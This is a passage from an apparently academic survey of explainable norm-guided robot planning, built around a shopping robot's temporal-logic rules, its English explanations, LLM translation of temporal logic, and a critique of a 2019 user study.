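Fionda and colleagues compare only trajectories of the same length. The definition of minimal evidence omits this restriction but needs it, because otherwise a longer trip could share all the listed facts and still end with the robot outside, holding the watch. Unlike the shopping robot's counterfactual trajectories, Fionda and colleagues' contrastive explanations may change any fact, so the watch can appear in the robot's hand at step 3 without the robot ever having picked it up. Such an explanation shows where the trip fell short of the rule, but not what the robot could have done to satisfy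 it.

The shopping robot does not currently use minimal evidence in its spoken answers. It keeps the evidence in memory in case a listener wants more proof.

### Changing the rules in conversation

The dialogue system that Kasenberg and colleagues described in 2019 also lets the owner edit the rules. "You must" and "you have to" add a requirement, and "you mustn't" and "you can't" add a ban. "You don't have to" removes a requirement, and "you may" removes a ban.

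The robot ranks each new rule above all its existing ones. In one of the published dialogues, the owner says after the trip that the robot must not leave the store, and then asks which rules it broke. The robot lists two violations: it did not leave with the watch, and it left the store. The second is odd because the owner had not yet given that rule when the robot left.

Adding a rule after the trip also undermines the "why" procedure. With the new ban in first place, the actual trip scores (1,0,1) for one forbidden exit, no thefts and one missing item. Staying in the shop would have scored (0,0,2), which is better. If the owner now asked "Why did you leave?", the robot would find an alternative that beats its actual trip, and the system cannot handle that case because it assumes the robot acted optimally. An honest answer would use the rules in force during the trip, so the robot would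 have to keep a copy of them.

The robot removes a rule only if an instruction matches it exactly. "You may leave the store" deletes the rule against leaving the store but not the rule against leaving with unpaid goods. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a later version could accept approximate matches or ask the owner which rule they mean. It could also show how it would behave with a new rule at several priorities and let the owner choose. They also note a security problem: anyone who can talk to the robot could remove its ban on theft. They propose accepting removals only from trusted users and perhaps making some moral norms permanent.

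To answer a "suppose" question, the robot plans a new trip under the imagined rules. When the owner asks it to suppose it had not been ordered to fetch things, the robot says it would simply have left. But without that order, every honest trip incurs no penalty, so buying the glasses would have been just as good. The robot must have some way of breaking ties, such as the preference for short trips.

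Suppositions can test a reason more directly than "why" questions. If the owner supposes that the robot may leave with things it has not bought, only the order to fetch things remains, and on the best trips the robot leaves with both items. It takes only one when leaving with unbought things is banned, so the ban affected its behaviour. The answer to a "why" question shows only that the alternative would have been worse under the existing rules.

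### Where the method runs out

When the robot answers that something was impossible, it cannot explain why. It gives the same reply whether it lacks the money or the shop does not stock the item. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and other planners, discussed later, are designed to address it.

The robot also has to know exactly how its world works and what state it is in. Suppose the watch's price has dropped so that the robot can afford both items, but its model still has the old price. It would buy the glasses and say that buying everything was impossible. That answer would correctly explain the robot's choice but be false about the shop. Arnold and colleagues leave open how a robot should admit to gaps in its knowledge or encourage people to correct its mistakes.

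Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. It grows exponentially with the number of formulas, because the product environment has to allow for every combination of machine states. A shop with ten items would need twenty formulas under the same two rules. With two internal states per machine, that makes up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, for every state of the shop. Many would never occur here, because the machines change state only at the door, but more would occur under rules about the course of the trip. Long formulas are also a problem, because a machine that recognises every bad prefix of a safe formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, as Kupferman and Vardi show. In the slides for their 2020 talk, Kasenberg and colleagues call their planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

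They also measure their method against four findings that Miller draws from research on how people explain things to each other: explanations are contrastive, people select a few causes, causes explain better than probabilities, and explaining is social.

The method does best on contrast, since every full answer compares what happened with an alternative. It also selects causes, but whenever it can, the robot attributes ψ to its own behaviour and rules. Someone who asks "Why didn't you bring the watch?" might instead want to know how the situation would have had to differ, or who gave the robot too little money. An answer that cites the rules is accurate, but an owner who forgot to hand over enough cash might learn more from the other answers.

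On the social side, the robot gives a short answer first and adds detail when the owner asks, which Arnold and colleagues consider useful when time is short. But the robot has no model of what the owner already knows or why they are asking, and it explains itself only when asked. The finding about probabilities doesn't apply in the shop, where nothing happens by chance, but it matters in settings where chance plays a part.

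### Worlds with chance

The planner itself can handle chance. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018), an earlier paper from the Tufts laboratory, notes that logics for conflicting obligations generally assume a deterministic world and are hard to adapt to one that involves chance. The shopping robot's planner avoids this restriction by comparing the average results of different plans.

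Strict priorities give awkward results when applied to averages, however. Suppose the till is next to the exit, and one time in a thousand the crowd pushes the robot out before it has paid. Going to the till then has an average penalty of about (0.001, 1), while leaving with nothing has a penalty of (0, 2). Because the planner compares theft first, the robot would leave with nothing to avoid a tiny risk of accidental theft.

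The robot could not answer, because its "why" procedure needs a single alternative trajectory. Kasenberg and colleagues expected that an extension would have to represent several trajectories or a probability distribution over them. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) still describes research on explaining planners that deal with chance as "relatively sparse", and says that much of explainable planning has focused on deterministic planners or on plans already carried out.

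The closest counterpart to the shopping robot's logic is the temporal logic defined in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022). It can express questions such as how likely a robot would have been to reach its goal safely if it had switched to a different policy five steps earlier. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

Their method treats each chance event as the result of a hidden random input. It uses the record of what happened to infer which inputs could have produced those events, then reruns the events with the same inputs and a different policy. This addresses the problem of bad luck, which the shopping robot's designers left open. If the robot broke a rule on an unlucky day, the method can estimate whether a different policy would have kept the rule with the same bad luck.

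The record usually fits many different hidden inputs, so the answer is a probability. It also depends on how the modeller represents those inputs. Kazemi and Paoletti point out that one common representation is very sensitive to the order in which the modeller lists the states, and they use one that isn't. They tested their logic on robots in simple grid worlds, with policies learned by neural networks. The questioner has to supply the alternative policy, so the logic does not replace the shopping robot's search for the best alternative under ranked rules.

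Other researchers explain whole policies. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) produces contrastive explanations of how several learning agents behave together. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) covers agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes and that cannot observe the full state of the world. The user proposes an alternative path, and the system compares the average values of chosen features under that path and under the agent's policy.

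The numbers of stolen and missing items could serve as such features, so the robot at the crowded till could report that going there carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of theft. According to Miller, people find a statistic like this unsatisfying unless they also hear the cause, so the robot would also need to mention the crowd by the door.

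## The shopping robot: turning formulas into English

The planner produces an explanation structure of formulas and lists of actions, which few owners could read. Kasenberg and colleagues wrote a program that turns each formula into a clause, such as "I leave the store while holding everything", and inserts the clauses into sentence templates. An existing library, SimpleNLG, handles surface realisation, the final step of conjugating verbs and ordering words grammatically. Building the clauses is harder, because the parts of a formula are rarely in the order an English speaker would mention them.

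### Which formulas the robot can express

The clause builder accepts far fewer formulas than the planner. A formula must have a single temporal operator, G or F, followed by one or more predicates joined by "and". "Not" may apply to the whole group or to individual predicates within it, as long as at least one predicate is not individually negated. The formula may begin by introducing variables, but each predicate may contain only one, and any other objects in it must be specific ones. The program can therefore express a rule that Bob must not injure anyone, ∀x. G ¬injures(bob, x), but not a rule that nobody may injure anybody, because "injures" would then contain two variables.

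The robot can thus obey rules that it cannot state. For example, the planner can handle ¬leftStore U bought(glasses), the order to stay in the store until it has bought the glasses, but the clause builder cannot express "until". Kasenberg and colleagues expect "or" to be fairly easy to add and combinations of temporal operators to be much harder. They also doubt that every VEL formula has a coherent English version.

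The designer writes the vocabulary by hand. Each predicate has a short English sentence, such as "I have bought o" for bought(o) or "o is on the shelf" for onShelf(o). Each object has a name, and each class of objects has a noun, which in the shop is "thing". Nothing checks these entries against the robot's sensors or its model of the shop. If the designer had defined holding(o) to be true of items in a basket as well, "I am holding the watch" could be false even though the program handled the logic correctly.

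### From the theft ban to a sentence

Here is how the program handles the rule against shoplifting. This version of the rule uses the action "leave" instead of the state "leftStore" from the previous section.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with the rule | ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Replace the counted variable with "for all" | ∀o. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Move "not" to the front | ¬∃o. F (leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
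| Turn the predicates into a clause | ¬∃o. "I eventually leave the store while holding o which I have not bought" |
| Replace the variable with a noun phrase | ¬ "I eventually leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought" |
| Drop "eventually" and apply "not" | "I do not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought" |

Moving "not" to the front turns G into F and "for all" into "exists" without changing the meaning. The formula can now be read as "a theft does not ever happen," which is how English speakers usually express a ban.

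To turn the predicates into a clause, the program first chooses a main verb. It ranks predicates without "not" ahead of those with it. Within each group, the robot's actions come first, then what it is in the middle of doing, then what it has finished doing, and finally statements about other things. Any remaining ties are broken by putting predicates without an object first, then those with a variable, then those with a particular object. In the theft ban, "leave" ranks first and becomes "I leave the store". Putting predicates without "not" first prevents sentences such as "I do not not leave the store".

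The program attaches the remaining predicates with "which" and "while". Whenever the clause mentions an object, the program puts all the unused predicates about that object in a "which" clause. Leaving involves no object, so the program takes the next predicate, holding(o), and adds it as "while holding o". This phrase mentions o, so ¬bought(o) becomes "which I have not bought". If the formula also contained a predicate about another object, such as onShelf(watch), the program would add a second "while" clause, "while the watch is on the shelf".

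The program then adds a determiner to the variable, using "every" for "for all" and "a" for "exists", but it changes "a" to "any" when the formula begins with "not". Finally, it drops "eventually", since "I did not buy the watch" already means the robot never bought it.

The English sentence depends on how the designer wrote the rule. If the rule used "leftStore" instead of "leave", the sorting would put holding(o) first, because the robot is still holding something but has finished leaving. The sentence would then be "I am not holding anything which I have not bought while having left the store". The planner would choose the same trip under either version, but this sentence is much harder to follow.

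### The ready-made sentences

Each kind of answer has its own template. The robot states its rules with "must", its actual trip in the past tense, and its counterfactual trip with "would have". The table shows the main templates, with the part that changes in the last column.

| Kind of answer | Template | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | I must … | leave the store while holding everything |
| False premise | a past-tense denial of the premise | I bought the glasses |
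| Impossible alternative | It was impossible for me to … | buy everything |
| Worse alternative | I could have … but that would have broken more important rules | left the store while holding everything |
| Equally good alternative | I could have … and that would not have broken more important rules | avoided buying the glasses |
| Comparison of violations | X is worse than Y | X: leaving the store while holding the glasses which I have not bought. Y: not leaving the store while holding the watch |

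If a rule is about something other than the robot, its English version begins with "I must make sure that". The alternative to buying the glasses is a negative clause, so the robot says "avoided" instead of the clumsy "I could have not bought the glasses". The robot gives the comparison only when the owner asks how the alternative would have been worse. For X, it lists just enough of the alternative's violations to outweigh those of the actual trip.

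### Reading the owner's questions

The robot also has to translate English questions into formulas. In the companion paper on dialogue, Kasenberg and colleagues use a parser based on combinatory categorial grammar, a theory in which the entry for each word specifies what kinds of phrase it can combine with. As the parser combines the words of a question, it builds up the question's meaning. Further processing translates that meaning into temporal logic and usually has to add the "eventually" that English speakers leave out.

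The parser accepts roughly the same small set of formulas as the clause builder, but its published grammar has only "for all" and "exists", with no counted variables. This makes it unclear what happens when an owner adds a rule by speaking, because the robot's wording of its own rules doesn't show whether a rule uses "for all" or counting.

### What the English leaves out

The order to fetch as many things as possible becomes "I must leave the store while holding everything" in English. This sounds like the "for all" version of the rule, which would give the robot no reason to buy the glasses alone. Kasenberg and colleagues considered using a phrase such as "as little as possible" for counted variables but decided it would make the sentences needlessly complex.

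The English version of the theft ban, "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought", also leaves out that stealing two items is worse than stealing one. The owner can recover part of this information by asking which rules the robot broke, because the robot names a separate item for each violation.

The phrase "more important rules" covers several situations. Suppose the designer had given the robot separate orders to fetch the glasses and the watch, with equal priority but weights of 3 and 2. If the owner asked why it didn't bring the watch instead, the robot would refer to more important rules, just as it does about theft. But two missing watches would outweigh a missing pair of glasses, while no number of missing items can outweigh a theft. An owner deciding how far to trust the robot with money would want to know which kind of importance the phrase refers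 to. The program has access to the priorities and weights, so a designer could write a different template for each case.

The English wording can also obscure whether the robot must carry everything out at once. The instruction to fetch things means that for each item, the robot must at some point leave the store holding it. If the robot could go back in, it could satisfy this by making two trips. "Leave the store while holding everything" more naturally means one trip with both items, which would be a different formula, F (leave ∧ ∀o. holding(o)). The difference doesn't matter here because the robot leaves the store only once. If it could re-enter, it might tell its owner that it could have left with everything, meaning one item at a time, when the owner was asking about a single trip.

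A parser could return every reading of an ambiguous sentence and let the owner choose. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes such a method for a logic that adds exact time limits to LTL. In a small comparison on five ambiguous sentences, ChatGPT found some valid readings but did not reliably list them all. It also returned formulas that matched no valid reading, mostly because it attached a condition to the wrong moment.

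A more literal translation would not solve these problems. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses fixed templates that turn G φ into "always φ holds" and φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds". Kasenberg and colleagues built a similar literal version of their robot for comparison, and its rule against theft contains the words "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". This keeps the operators in order but drops the brackets, so a reader could think the robot must always stay in the store, always hold the thing and never buy it. The clause builder's sentence conveys the rule more accurately, although it is less literal.

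### Simplifying the formula first

Many different formulas have the same meaning, and some are much easier to put into English than others. The clause builder makes only one hand-picked change of this kind, moving "not" to the front. In *Generating Succinct English Text from FOL Formulae* (2015), Roman Kutlak and Kees van Deemter instead search for simpler versions of a formula in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "exists" without temporal operators. They also use background facts to shorten it. For example, the shopping robot can hold only items it has picked up, so "picked up and is holding" can be shortened to "is holding".

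Such a shortcut preserves the meaning only for listeners who know the same background facts. Kutlak and van Deemter applied their method to the conditions and effects of a planner's actions, which is close to what the shopping robot needs. Kasenberg and colleagues did not test the method against their own program and think it would need considerable adaptation.

Van Deemter later worked on LoLa, a system that simplifies a first-order formula by logical equivalences before translating it. Calò, van der Werf and colleagues built LoLa by extending an earlier program by the computer scientist Aarne Ranta, as described in *Enhancing and Evaluating the Grammatical Framework Approach to Logic-to-Text Generation*. According to the thesis *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, LoLa was effective in both automatic and human evaluations. But a program still has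 to choose among equivalent formulas, and *Is Shortest Always Best?* (Calò, Levy and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it should choose the shortest.

Ranta has continued with rule-based translation. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a program that turns computer-checked mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish. It first translates a formula into an abstract grammatical structure that all these languages share, and then applies the rules of each language. For example, the English rules record whether a subject is singular or plural, so the program writes "x is even" but "x and y are even".

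Ranta argues for this approach by pointing to a problem with how people use language models for mathematics. If a model translates a theorem into formal code, a proof checker can verify that the proof is correct, but not that the code expresses the theorem the user had in mind. The model can also make mistakes when translating the code back into English. A rule-based translator can cover the whole formal language and always translates a given construction in the same way. Ranta acknowledges the usual complaints that such translators are stiff and take a lot of work to build, and considers fluency the hardest problem.

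Informath's techniques are also reversible, so the same rules can serve for reading and writing. The shopping robot uses separate programs for the two tasks, and these can be inconsistent. For example, its clause builder turns both counted variables and "for all" into "every", while the parser's grammar recognises only "for all". With a single reversible grammar, the designers would have had to find a different English phrase for each.

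### Neural networks as translators

Instead of writing rules, researchers can also train a neural network on pairs of formulas and sentences. An early example, *Neural sentence generation from formal semantics* (Manome, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2018), used a parser to convert 50,000 English sentences into formulas, then trained a network to turn the formulas back into the sentences. The network could use only the nouns, verbs and other content words in the formula, plus a fixed list of function words such as "the" and "on".

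BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, measures how many words and phrases a sentence shares with a reference. It is a poor test of meaning because it scores "No one visited the old man" and "Someone visited the old man" as very similar. Manome and colleagues parsed the original and generated sentences and used a theorem prover to check whether each followed from the other. Both checks succeeded for 90.8% of 400 test sentences with their best network, compared with 58.8% for a rule-based generator.

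Even this stricter test can detect only differences that the formulas represent. Manome and colleagues deliberately left the distinctions between singular and plural and between "a" and "the" out of their formulas, so their network had no information about them when it turned "a man is sitting on the couch" into "the men are sitting on a couch". The shopping robot's logic also cannot represent some things an owner might care about, so a check against the logic would miss errors about them in the robot's sentences.

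More recent networks write fluently but still make logical mistakes. In *FOL2NS*, a master's project, Jia (2026) trained T5, a fairly small language model, to turn first-order formulas into English. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical, but fewer than half of those for complex formulas fully preserved the logical structure. The model often turned "one or the other but not both" into a plain "or".

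The paper's introductory example contains another such mistake. Part of its formula means that no chef both lives in the zone and is thoughtful, but the model translated this as "the chef neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful". The formula allows a chef to meet one of these conditions, but the translation allows neither. In the shop, the same mistake would turn "I must not both hold the watch and leave" into "I must neither hold the watch nor leave".

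In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) tested much larger models with a round trip. A model translates a formula into English, then translates the English back without access to the original. A theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The model can pass with a bad English sentence only if it makes a second mistake that cancels the first. None of the 17 models correctly translated more than half of the logical formulas with over 20 operators, except in one set with a very regular structure that Karia and colleagues had used to tune their prompts.

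These models are now old, and the shopping robot's rules have far fewer than 20 operators, but the test is still useful. If applied to the robot's rule about fetching things, it would probably show that counting had been lost, because most translators would turn "everything" into "for all".

### Language models and temporal logic

Most recent work on language models and temporal logic concerns translating English into formulas, which the robot needs for questions and new rules. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, produced a correct LTL formula for only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of its mistakes was to require an output immediately when the original allowed it to come later. The shopping robot drops "eventually" when it turns formulas into English, whereas a translator working in the other direction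 has to recognize when the word belongs, because people leave it out.

A formula can also be well-formed without having the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose output is valid LTL 93.7% of the time but matches the meaning of the English only 27.8% of the time. On the same test, older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the meaning 7% to 15% of the time, depending on the model and whether they saw examples.

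In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, giving it twenty examples. Across three levels of difficulty, its error rates were 42% to 55% for the logic with time limits and 50% to 65% for LTL. A T5 model trained for the task had an error rate of about 2% on its own benchmark. But NL2TL, the system this model comes from, got 6.8% right on the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, so accuracy on one set of sentences is a poor guide to accuracy on another. Models newer than GPT-5.2 would probably do better, though not perfectly, because the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting formulas.

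Ordinary users have a hard time noticing these errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that someone without training in formal methods can't easily tell whether a valid formula has the intended meaning. One remedy is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original instruction.

Wang and colleagues measured how well this works. One language model translated each formula back into English, and another judged whether the result agreed with the instruction in its logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. For the logic with time limits, this score ranked a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Asking GPT-5.2 for five translations and seeing how many agreed did about as well, at 66%. Combining the two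 checks raised this to 71%, because disagreement between translations reveals when the model is unsure, while translating back can reveal a misreading that it repeats every time. The combined score reached 92% on another logic, for arranging objects in space, with a different and more accurate translator.

Their system then accepts a formula only if its score is good enough. It sets the threshold so that, on average, it accepts a wrong formula for no more than a chosen share of all instructions. With a limit of 10%, it accepted formulas for about 35% of the instructions for the logic with time limits, so more than a quarter of the accepted formulas could still be wrong. For a rule against theft, a robot would do better to read its formula back to the owner and ask whether it is right.

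### When a language model supplies the counterfactual

A designer could skip the formulas and ask a language model to explain its own decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know what they would have done in other circumstances. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected the model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew exactly which changes would alter its answer. They then asked the model to change a person's details so that it would have given the opposite prediction, and checked its reply in a new conversation.

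When simply asked for such a change, the seven models succeeded at this task 97% of the time on average. But the changes were usually far larger than necessary. Across three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 2.9% of the time. In a task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house available. This is like explaining why the robot left the watch behind by comparing that choice with stealing everything in the shop.

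When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, success on the income task fell to 36% because the models made changes too small to alter their own predictions. Across the three tasks, the models found the smallest change in 14.9% of cases. In a check on one model, 91% of the failed changes still failed under all fifty rewordings of the task, so unstable predictions do not explain the failures.

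Larger models do better on a looser version of the test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten models to edit a text so that its own classification of the text would change, but did not test whether a smaller edit would have been enough. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Asking a model to list the words behind its decision first made its edits look more like a human explanation, but did not consistently make them more successful.

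Such explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanations. But even if explanations help on average, the one the owner gets for a particular decision may be wrong.

The shopping robot's planner computes what the robot would have done. A language model could make the resulting sentences more natural, and could replace the templates' "everything" with "as many things as I can afford". The planner should still supply the alternative trip and the rules that trip breaks, and the program can translate the finished sentence back into logic to check for a missing "not".

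## The experiment on the shopping robot's answers

In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues ran what they called a preliminary evaluation of the robot's English. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 89, because a technical fault prevented one person from seeing the robot's conversations. The participants' average age was 35, and 54 of them were men. Each person read five written conversations between a human and the shopping robot, one at a time, and rated each on three statements.

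### Three versions of the robot

One group read five conversations showing the full system's real output. The robot lists its rules, its actions and the rule it broke in one conversation, and answers the "why" questions discussed earlier in the other four.

The other two groups read weaker versions, or baselines. The surface baseline was meant to have the same content in worse English, so a program translated each formula word for word and put the result into a ready-made sentence. For the content baseline, Kasenberg and colleagues wrote short answers by hand that mention that the robot compared alternatives but never name a rule or describe another trip. The table shows each version's answer, slightly shortened, to "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?"

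| Version | First answer | Follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | It could have "left the store while holding everything", at the price of breaking more important rules | How it would have done so, which rule it would have broken, and why that is worse |
| Surface baseline | It could have made false the formula "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing", at the same price | The same three, with the rules as literal formulas |
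| Content baseline | "The alternative would have broken more important rules." | None |

The surface baseline's answer is both clumsy and wrong. The formula the answer quotes was already false on the real trip, because the robot left without the watch. It would have been true on the alternative trip, in which the robot leaves with both items. A reader who worked through the sentence would therefore come away with the reverse of the correct explanation. In this answer at least, the baseline differs from the full system in meaning as well as in style.

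### The ratings

For each conversation, people chose one of five replies, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", to these statements:

- Intelligibility: "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate."
- Mental model: "I understand how the robot makes decisions."
- Trust: "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way."

Kasenberg and colleagues expected the full system to beat both baselines on trust and on mental model, which is a person's own picture of how something works. They expected it to beat only the surface baseline on intelligibility, because the content baseline was already in ordinary English.

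| Rating | F(2,86) | Effect size | Full system vs surface baseline | Full system vs content baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 14.26 | .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Mental model | 16.82 | .28 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | 5.70 | .12 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The F values come from an analysis of variance, a standard way to compare the averages of several groups. People who read the same version give different ratings, so the averages of the three groups would differ somewhat by chance. F divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them. If the version made no difference, F would usually be close to 1, and with this many people it would exceed about 3.1 only one time in twenty. All three values are well above 3.1.

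The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the version people read. The version accounts for a quarter of the variation in intelligibility ratings and about an eighth of the variation in trust ratings. The rest is disagreement among people who read the same version. These figures don't show how far apart the groups were on the five-point scale, and Kasenberg and colleagues do not report the averages, so we can't tell whether, for example, the full system moved people from "disagree" to "neutral" or from "agree" to "strongly agree".

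The 86 is the number of people minus the number of groups, so each person entered the analysis once. Kasenberg and colleagues must therefore have combined each person's five ratings of a statement into a single score, probably an average, so the results don't show whether people found "It was impossible for me to buy everything" as helpful as the longer answer about theft.

The last two columns compare the groups in pairs. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions had the same effect, and researchers by convention accept a difference when p is below .05. The full system's advantage in trust over the content baseline does not meet that threshold. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, but then conclude that the study confirmed their hypothesis about trust against both baselines, when it did so against only one. When they summarised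 the study in 2020, they correctly claimed an advantage in trust over only one baseline.

The nonsignificant result for trust leaves open whether people trusted the two versions equally, because a comparison with about thirty people per group reliably detects only fairly large differences. For the same reason, the two baselines may also differ, although the study found no significant difference between them on any rating.

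Surprisingly, the full system also beat the content baseline on intelligibility. "The alternative was impossible" is grammatical, but people were less sure what the robot meant by it. They were probably rating how informative the answer was as well as how easy it was to read.

### What made the full system better?

The full system and the content baseline differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences on the ratings. The full system names its rules, describes the other trip, and continues the conversation, while the content baseline gives the reader one sentence. A longer conversation might raise the ratings by itself, regardless of how its content was chosen.

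The baseline was also easy to beat. When asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it had "no rule-related reason", a phrase few people would use. Kasenberg and colleagues wrote the baseline's answers themselves, so the comparison does not show how the full system would do against another research group's explanations.

In 2019, they took the results as evidence for both their way of choosing what to say and their way of saying it. In 2020, they withdrew the first claim, noting that the ratings do not support the explanation algorithm, which all three versions shared. The search for the best alternative trip, the most original part of the system, therefore remains untested on people.

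They also wrote that their results agree with an earlier finding by Brian Lim and colleagues that explanations increase trust. But every participant read some kind of explanation. To show that explaining helps, the study would have needed a group that saw the robot's actions without any explanation.

### Trust in the same robot

All three groups read about the same robot, which made the same trip and obeyed the same rules in every version, so it deserved the same amount of trust from each group. Since the groups trusted it to different degrees, at least one must have trusted it too much or too little, but the study doesn't show which. The full system may have corrected an undeserved suspicion, or its answers may have been appealing enough to make people trust a robot they knew very little about.

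Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measures for explainable AI* that people always have a mixture of justified and unjustified trust in a computer, and that good explanations should help them know when to rely on it and when not to. A study can test whether explanations do this only if the robot sometimes deserves distrust. The shopping robot never steals, and the only rule it breaks is an order it could not have carried out honestly.

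The trust statement is also ambiguous because a single answer must cover both whether the robot is principled and whether it obeys norms. Suppose a designer ranked the order to fetch things above the ban on theft. The robot would then act on principle every time, paying for one item and stealing the other. Someone who understood this robot might agree that it is principled but disagree that it obeys norms.

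One statement per attitude is weak evidence. As Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) explain in *Perceived System Predictability*, researchers who use several statements can check whether the answers are related as they should be if all of them reflect the same attitude, which is impossible with only one. The paper's own questionnaire on how predictable a system feels has six statements, selected from sixty. The three ratings of the shopping robot also follow much the same pattern, with the full system ahead and the baselines level with each other. This pattern would be expected if people had understood more and therefore trusted more, but a general liking for the friendlier conversation would also produce it.

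### Feeling that you understand

The mental-model statement measures whether people *think* they understand how the robot decides. In their survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call this subjective understanding. To show objective understanding, people have to perform a task, such as predicting what the system will do with a new input.

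Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A coloured band was meant to mark the part of each curve that had determined its class. For some people the band was in the right place, and for others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. People then had to predict the AI's decisions, and guessing would be right half the time.

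People given correct bands predicted 69% of the decisions, while those given the worst bands predicted 52.5%, hardly better than guessing. Yet 37% of the people with the worst bands agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct ones. Ratings and predictions were related only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then the correlations were between .28 and .43, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full version of the shopping robot does give correct answers, so its ratings probably carry some information, but they are a weak substitute for a test.

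Schuff and colleagues found almost no simple correlation (.05) between how predictable a system felt to people and how well they predicted it. The system judged whether sentences were positive or negative, and showed how much each word counted. Showing this with coloured highlighting instead of a bar chart of the same numbers made the system feel more predictable, but didn't improve people's predictions. Making the system more random worsened their predictions but didn't change how predictable it felt. A more flexible analysis, which allowed for other differences between people, linked a stronger feeling of predictability to somewhat better predictions, and higher trust to worse ones.

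People can also learn something without noticing. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed 120 people clips of a program playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Most groups could ask why it did or did not do something, and it answered by tracing how an action would lead to the program's goals. Afterwards, people watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action, scoring two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a mistake.

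People who had read these explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16, compared with 8.5 for people who had seen none. Always answering "I don't know" would have earned 8, so the second group had learned almost nothing. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the program or how much they trusted it. Madumal and colleagues would have missed the benefit if they had relied on ratings like those in the shopping study.

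### A test by prediction

Before Kasenberg and colleagues ran their study, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) had recommended prediction tasks in *Metrics for Explainable AI* as a quick way to examine a person's mental model. They advise researchers to also ask people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, because a person can be right by luck or for a bad reason. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 23 people who were given correct explanations predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, but only 12 of them could name the pattern behind those decisions.

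For the shopping robot, researchers could change the shop and ask people to predict what the robot will do. The best questions are those that a likely misunderstanding would cause people to answer wrongly. In these examples, the first number in each pair is the number of stolen items and the second is the number of missing items, as before.

| New shop | What the robot does | A likely wrong prediction | The misunderstanding |
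|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items, no money | leaves with nothing (0,10) | steals them all (10,0) | enough missing items outweigh a theft |
| Glasses and hat at $25, watch at $50; the robot has $50 | buys the glasses and hat (0,1) | buys the watch (0,2) | the robot wants the most valuable thing |
| Glasses and watch, money for both | buys both (0,0) | buys the glasses (0,1) | its owner sent it for the glasses |

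The first two shops would also show whether readers are misled because the English omits the strict ranking of the rules and the counting of items. If many readers of the full system's answers failed on these shops, the designers would know which sentences to rewrite, which they could not learn from a rating of "neutral".

Marking each prediction right or wrong would be too crude. In the original shop, the robot has no reason to prefer the glasses to the watch, so someone who predicts the watch has understood it perfectly. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairer score, which Sujay Koujalgi and colleagues proposed in 2024. The score is the value the agent assigns to its chosen move minus the value it assigns to the move the person predicted, so a prediction with the same value as the chosen move scores zero. In a study where 69 people predicted the moves of an AI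 playing a larger form of tic-tac-toe, right-or-wrong marking revealed a noticeable difference between two sets of explanations on one of 17 predictions, and the graded score revealed differences on six.

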